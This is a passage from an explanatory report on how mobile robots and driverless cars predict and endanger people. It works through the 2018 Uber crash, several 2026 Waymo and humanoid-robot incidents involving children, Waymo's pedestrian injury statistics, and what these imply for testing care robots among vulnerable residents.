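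Researchers could instead count interventions by an independent stopping system. If a better forecast reduced these from 5% of encounters to 2.5%, about 900 encounters with each forecast would be enough to detect the difference. The forecasts should differ only in accuracy, with the same planner, top speed and update rate. Researchers could do this by adding errors of known size and direction to the output of a single forecasting program. They could then see whether interventions increase steadily with the size of the error, or only when the forecast predicts that someone will arrive later than they actually do.

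The robot would have to move at its intended everyday speed, among people who turn suddenly, carry things and forget it is there. If it is meant for a nursing home, some of the people should be old or use walking frames. For the most dangerous encounters, researchers could replace the person with a padded dummy that measures force. They would also need separate cameras to record every encounter, because if the robot's stopping system failed to detect someone, it wouldn't intervene, and the encounter would look safe in its log.

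## What goes wrong outside the laboratory

Experiments have been too small to measure how often robots hurt people, but accident reports can show how it happens. A robot may fail to detect a person, misclassify her, predict her movement wrongly, or predict it correctly but too late to stop. It may also hurt someone without having tried to predict anyone's actions. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, especially the robotaxis of the American company Waymo.

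| Incident | Harm | Cause, as far as anyone has established it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | A pedestrian died | The software misclassified her, predicted her path wrongly and responded too late |
| Waymo car, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Minor injuries to a child | Undetermined, but the car may have detected her late |
| Waymo car, San Francisco, August 2026 | None | The father and Waymo disagree about whether anything went wrong |
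| Humanoid robots at two shows, March and June 2026 | Blows to two children, with no serious injuries reported | In June, and probably in March, the robot was not predicting anyone |

None of these is clearly a failure to detect someone at all. Such a failure would not appear in a robot's own log, so investigators need another source, like the school surveillance camera that recorded the Santa Monica collision.

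### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

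| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
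| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and relied on the usual goal for her new class. For vehicles and bicycles, that goal was to follow their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no set goal either, but the software might have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

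This was a fatal case of the missing-goal problem from inverse planning. If she kept a fairly steady pace, a much simpler constant-velocity model that used all her tracked positions could have predicted that she would cross in front of the car, however the software classified her. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed.

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Stopping within those limits takes about 42 m, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time.

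When the software did detect the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Steady braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the car's speed at impact to about 17 mph and its kinetic energy to a fifth.

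The car had a separate emergency braking system, made by Volvo, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from how each system responded to the emergency.

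Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the two systems conflicted. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other factors. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, which shows that a long record of uneventful trips can be poor evidence of how a car will handle a rare situation.

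### A child between stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

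In Waymo's slightly different account, quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), the child came from behind a double-parked SUV and the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her.

If Waymo's figures are right, a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225.

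The speed limit was 25 mph at the collision site but 15 mph in a school zone that ended about 12 m earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no separate figure for the car's speed in the school zone.

That account also leaves out when the car detected the girl, so we can't yet tell whether it detected her too late or predicted her actions wrongly. If the queue hid her until she stepped out, the car could not have inferred her intentions any sooner, but it could have estimated the chance that a child would appear. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According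 to EVMagz (2026), the regulator wants to know whether the car was cautious enough given those signs.

### A toddler who fell in the road

In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. A Waymo car had been waiting at a stop sign. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father saw the car start to move as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to block its way, and the car stopped about 4 m from them. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says its sensors had detected them both and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

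The two accounts differ on whether the father moved first or the car stopped first. If the father moved first, the car may have stopped for him and the stroller, and nobody can tell from the stop alone whether it would have stopped for his daughter. If the car stopped first, it may have done nothing wrong. The car's recordings could show which happened first.

Even by Waymo's account, the car failed to reassure the father. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it appeared to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it would yield, but he didn't wait to see whether it would. That was reasonable, because waiting would have left him no time to act if the signal was wrong. A car that modelled his beliefs might have stayed at the stop sign until they had finished crossing.

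Theory of mind is much less useful for predicting a fall, because the person does not intend it. The same is true of a 2023 accident that Maxwell also mentions, in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit and then dragged the pedestrian. To prevent the dragging, the robotaxi would have needed to detect that someone was still in contact with it, rather than predict where they would go.

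### How often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians

Waymo calculates its own injury rates and publishes them with its method. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, so its cars had 93% fewer. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

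Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Its human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect the areas where its cars drive most, and raises it because police are not told about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. This last correction makes the comparison slightly more favourable to Waymo. Without it, the expected number of crashes drops from 93 to about 63, and the reduction shrinks from 93% to 89%.

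Seven crashes are also few enough for chance to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying number runs from about 3 to 14, which corresponds to a reduction of between 84% and 97% if the human benchmark is exact. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles in an earlier paper, so the result has held up while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

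This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers would on the same kinds of road. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting people, because the cars may also see better, drive more slowly or brake sooner. The injury count also excludes near misses.

### What carries over to robots indoors

Lessons from these crashes apply to the care robot. It should keep tracking the resident even if it can't tell whether she is a person or a piece of furniture. It should brake hard even when it can only soften a collision, unless braking would spill hot tea or make the robot fall. Its main software should not be able to switch off its stopping system. The Santa Monica collision is also a reason for it to slow down before a doorway, even if it hasn't detected anyone.

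Waymo's injury rate does not apply to care robots. Kerbs, lanes and signals keep cars away from people for most of each mile, but a care robot shares the whole floor with them. If it travels at 1 m/s for eight hours a day and has 1,000 close encounters in that time, it passes someone every 29 m on average. It may also have to come within arm's reach of someone to hand over a cup.

A care home would learn more from the number of injuries a robot causes per encounter than per mile. It would also need a human benchmark, such as how often carers bump into residents or spill drinks on them.

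### Humanoids at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot weighing about 32 kg kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, in north-west China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that the robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing a programmed kung-fu routine. The organisers said that the boy had no serious injuries and did not need to go to hospital. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a video in which the boy doubles over and collapses after a spinning kick.

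According to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, the boy's parents said staff were controlling the robot and it was not autonomous. Both accounts could be true, since an operator can start a programmed routine. The robot was not predicting what the audience would do in either account.

Prediction would have helped only if the robot could stop the kick, which is hard to do safely while spinning on one leg. Suppose its leg reaches 0.8 m and it needs half a second to put its foot down without falling. A child running at 2 m/s covers 1 m in that time, so the robot would have to react while the child was still 1.8 m away. A fence at that distance would also keep the child out of reach, without any sensors. Organisers of such shows can't rely on the draft international standard for balancing robots, because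 it excludes places open to the public.

Kowal also reports that a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face in March 2026, again without serious injury. Two widely shared videos can't establish an injury rate, because they don't show how many similar performances pass without incident or how many minor injuries nobody films.

### How bystanders treat robots

Robots that clean floors or deliver parcels meet people who have not agreed to work with them. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but they often got in people's way.

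In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of two pairs of travellers, who also stopped. After a few seconds, the travellers began to walk round it. The robot then set off into the new path of a mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past in time. The travellers couldn't tell whether the robot had stopped to let them through. A robot with a second-order theory of mind might have predicted that they would think it had stopped to let them go first, and waited until they had passed.

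Other clips show problems that better forecasts of people's paths would not have solved. One robot headed for a gap in a café queue, stopped when people made room for it, and eventually went round the queue. It also cleaned back and forth outside a busy toilet, forcing travellers to snatch their bags out of its way. Another got stuck among passengers leaving a plane until a cleaning supervisor drove it away. A robot can easily predict that people in a queue will stand still, but it also has to recognise that it shouldn't drive between them.

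Brown and colleagues chose clips that illustrated these difficulties, so the study doesn't show how often they occur. But a frail person who had to hurry as the mother did might fall, and the robot's log would record no contact.

Other bystanders ignore robots. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues placed a remote-controlled delivery robot in three public places over nine days and made it appear stuck. At first, most people walked past, paying it little attention. The researchers added a flag that waved and pointed, but this did not significantly increase the number who engaged with the robot, so they also tried a beep. In earlier studies they cite, some people cleared obstacles and pushed delivery robots through heavy snow. A robot can't safely assume either response, and someone who ignores it while it is stuck may not be watching when it starts to move.

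Children may treat the robot as a toy. Brown and colleagues cite early observations of children who discovered they could play with a robot's sensors. This behavior is difficult to predict with inverse planning, because a child who jumps in front of a robot to make it stop isn't trying to reach any place on the robot's list of goals. The game also tests the stopping system repeatedly. If the system fails once in 10,000 attempts, a child who triggers it 50 times in an afternoon has a 0.5% chance of being in front of the robot when it fails.

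### People for whom errors are likelier or more harmful

All four of the 2026 incidents with cars and humanoids involved children. That doesn't prove children are at greater risk, since journalists are more likely to report an accident if it involves a child. But there are good reasons to expect robots to make more mistakes about some people, or to do them more harm.

| Group | Why a robot may predict them badly | Why a mistake may do more harm |
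|---|---|---|
| Young children | They change direction suddenly, play with robots and can disappear behind a kitchen counter | Their heads are lower, and they may not recognise danger |
| Frail older people | They may pause, shuffle or reach for support | A light push or a hurried step can cause a fall |
| Wheelchair users | Their legs don't show which way they will go | They can't step sideways out of the way |

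A person's size also changes how a collision affects them. In the simple collision model used earlier, a 15 kg child experiences 20% less force than the 40 kg adult but accelerates more than twice as much.

The Uber crash suggests a further risk for residents who use wheelchairs or walking frames. The software switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object while she was pushing a bicycle. A badly trained classifier could misclassify these residents in the same way. One crash can't show how common such errors are, but developers can test for them by checking whether a person's classification stays the same as they cross the room.

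The evidence on error and injury rates for these groups is much weaker. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are too few to compare children with adults. The airport study did not measure error rates, and everyone in the tower-building experiment was under 40.

An overall error rate would hide even a large difference between groups of people. Suppose wheelchair users account for 2% of a care robot's encounters. If the robot wrongly predicts 1% of their movements and 0.1% of everyone else's, its overall error rate is 0.118%, barely above the rate for everyone else. Confirming that the error rate for wheelchair users is below 0.1% would take 3,000 encounters with them, or 150 days if the robot has 1,000 encounters a day. Testers could reach that number much sooner by recruiting wheelchair users.
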